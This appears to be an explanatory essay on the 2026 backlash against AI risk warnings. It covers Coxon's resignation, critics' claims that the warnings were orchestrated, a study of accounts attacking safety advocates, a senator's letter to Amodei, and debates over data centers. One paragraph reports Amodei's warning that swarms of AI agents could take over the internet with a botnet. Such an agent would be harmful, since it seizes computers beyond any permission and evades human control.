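Fortune observed that before September, people in politics could rarely talk about human extinction from AI without risking their careers. Coxon's resignation changed that within days. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that polling by Blue Rose Research suggested AI's prominence in the public's mind rose more in one week than it had in the previous year. Some critics then called the warnings irresponsible, and others suspected that somebody had organized them.

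Andrew Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, made the argument closest to Baker's, though he was responding to the September warnings, not to Baker. He wrote that AI leaders were projecting their own anxiety onto everyone else, and that millions of people too busy to follow the subject were understandably "freaked out". He thought the leaders might well be sincere but called it "ridiculous and irresponsible" to talk this way.

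Sharp supported this with Amodei's record. In 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI had considered GPT-2, a primitive model by today's standards, too dangerous to release. His 2025 warning about entry-level jobs included a forecast of 20% unemployment. In September 2026 he worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The GPT-2 example is the most damaging because the feared harm didn't occur. The periods covered by the other two forecasts had not ended, and the botnet warning will be fairly easy to check by the fall of 2027.

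He also responded to several disaster scenarios. Launching nuclear weapons almost always requires several people to act, and most large companies and banks keep offline backups of their records. These are good reasons to doubt that AI could start a nuclear war or erase everyone's savings, but they don't address job losses, which worry far more Americans.

Sharp's remedy differed from Baker's. He had little hope that AI leaders would change, and wanted the public to treat them as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". If people did that, Amodei could keep issuing warnings without doing the damage Baker feared.

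The claim that this was organized came from Parker Thayer, a researcher. Ough (2026) wrote in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that Thayer had looked at which accounts promoted Coxon's post in its first minutes, when attention affects how widely X shows it. He found many people already known for warning about extinction, and argued that they belonged to funding networks that overlap with those of the AI companies. Two of the funders, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, had also invested in Anthropic. Thayer called the post the start of a sophisticated operation to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Musk replied that somebody had been preparing this "psy op" for a long time.

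Thayer's evidence doesn't show much planning. People who have feared AI for years would naturally be the first to share an insider's warning, whoever paid their salaries. Coxon also accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives two months before its share sale, which would be unlikely to help its investors. And Musk himself soon endorsed developing ways to control the pace of AI, according to Johnston.

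This theory is also hard to combine with Baker's. Baker thought the warnings hurt AI companies, while Musk and Thayer thought they helped the biggest ones. Both could be true only if the warnings hurt the whole industry but led to rules that hurt small companies more. Sacks believes roughly this. Anthropic would then have to accept fewer data centers and an angrier public in exchange for weaker competition, even though its most serious competitors are large enough to comply with the same rules.

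Johnston, who writes for the newsletter Model Republic, turned the accusation against the critics of AI warnings. He collected more than 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted the attacks into nine types, such as calling safety advocates a "doomer cult" or linking them to the "woke left". Every type became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, political groups funded by the industry, or *All-In*.

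These ties matter because readers had reason to think the annoyance with doomsayers was spontaneous. But Johnston searched for accounts that were already making these attacks, so he can't say what share of all critics have links to the industry. Some of the accounts he found had no known links, including a few on the left that dismiss the danger as corporate hype. A sudden rise in attacks doesn't prove coordination either, since the critics had all just seen the same post. Johnston accepted that well-funded groups were promoting the warnings too.

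Baker's connection to this activity is indirect, since he spoke on *All-In* about three weeks before the surge that Johnston studied. The White House did take part, sharing a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", a reference to the charitable movement that funds much AI safety work. Trump also called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", but days later he signed the Accord with the companies.

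Coxon had given up his job to say something alarming, yet some people suspected his post was a publicity stunt. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, took this suspicion as a sign of how deeply people distrust everyone in the industry, especially its leaders. That fits Amodei's diagnosis but not his hope that companies keep the public's trust by being honest about risk.

### A senator and a share sale

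On October 5, shortly before Anthropic's share sale, Republican Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio took the complaint directly to Amodei, writing to object to his "alarmist approach". Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that Moreno wanted Amodei to talk more about national security, including how AI can defend against the threats he describes. This is close to Baker's advice, but with a focus on defense instead of medicine. However, Moreno based his case on Coxon's resignation and Amodei's statements, including his estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly".

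Moreno said he didn't understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings in a product that Amodei said might kill them. But the law requires companies that sell shares to describe what could go wrong, and they can be sued for leaving out something important. Amodei could hardly reassure investors after warning the public for years. Investors still bought the shares, and the November offering was the largest on record.

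Anthropic warned potential investors in its prospectus about risks from US government action, according to Stan. Public hostility had not stopped customers from buying Claude, so government action was probably the main way it could hurt the company. Baker's worry about the business therefore had some basis. However, the government had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 in June, and investors would have needed to know about that risk even if Amodei had never frightened anyone.

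### Did either man change his mind?

About two weeks after his post, Baker held the same view of data centers but blamed their opponents instead of Amodei. On an Andreessen Horowitz podcast, summarized by the Chinese financial journalist 龙 in *知名科技投资人Gavin Baker：所有人都在担心AI过度建设，但真正的风险可能是建设不足*, he said the real danger was building too little. His host, David George, expected a shortage of computing power to last until perhaps 2028, with political resistance causing further delays. If prices rose, George said, only rich people and big companies could afford AI, and the opponents of data centers would then complain about an inequality they had caused. Baker agreed that the inequality would arise because "they" wouldn't let the industry build.

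In that exchange, Baker blamed the opponents rather than anyone who had frightened them. He also expressed less worry than in August that negative opinion was making business difficult for AI companies. He said he had spent the summer asking people across the industry whether any number in their business was getting worse, and had found none. Demand had accelerated in July and again in August.

Some of Baker's figures suggest that developers could answer the opposition with money rather than messaging. He estimated that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $50 billion and earns that back in nine or ten months. If he is even roughly right, developers could cover their neighbors' higher electricity bills and still make a great deal of money. For example, giving a town $500 million would add 1% to the cost and, at that rate, delay the payback by only about three days. Baker did follow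 his own advice about being positive, claiming that data centers were creating many well-paid blue-collar jobs.

Amodei moved further from Baker's advice. Four weeks after their exchange, he published his call to slow AI down, which warned about the botnet. According to Stan, he also told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him". Altman changed his position more than either of them, but in both directions. By August he had admitted he had been too gloomy about jobs, and in September he joined Amodei in calling for ways to control the pace of AI.
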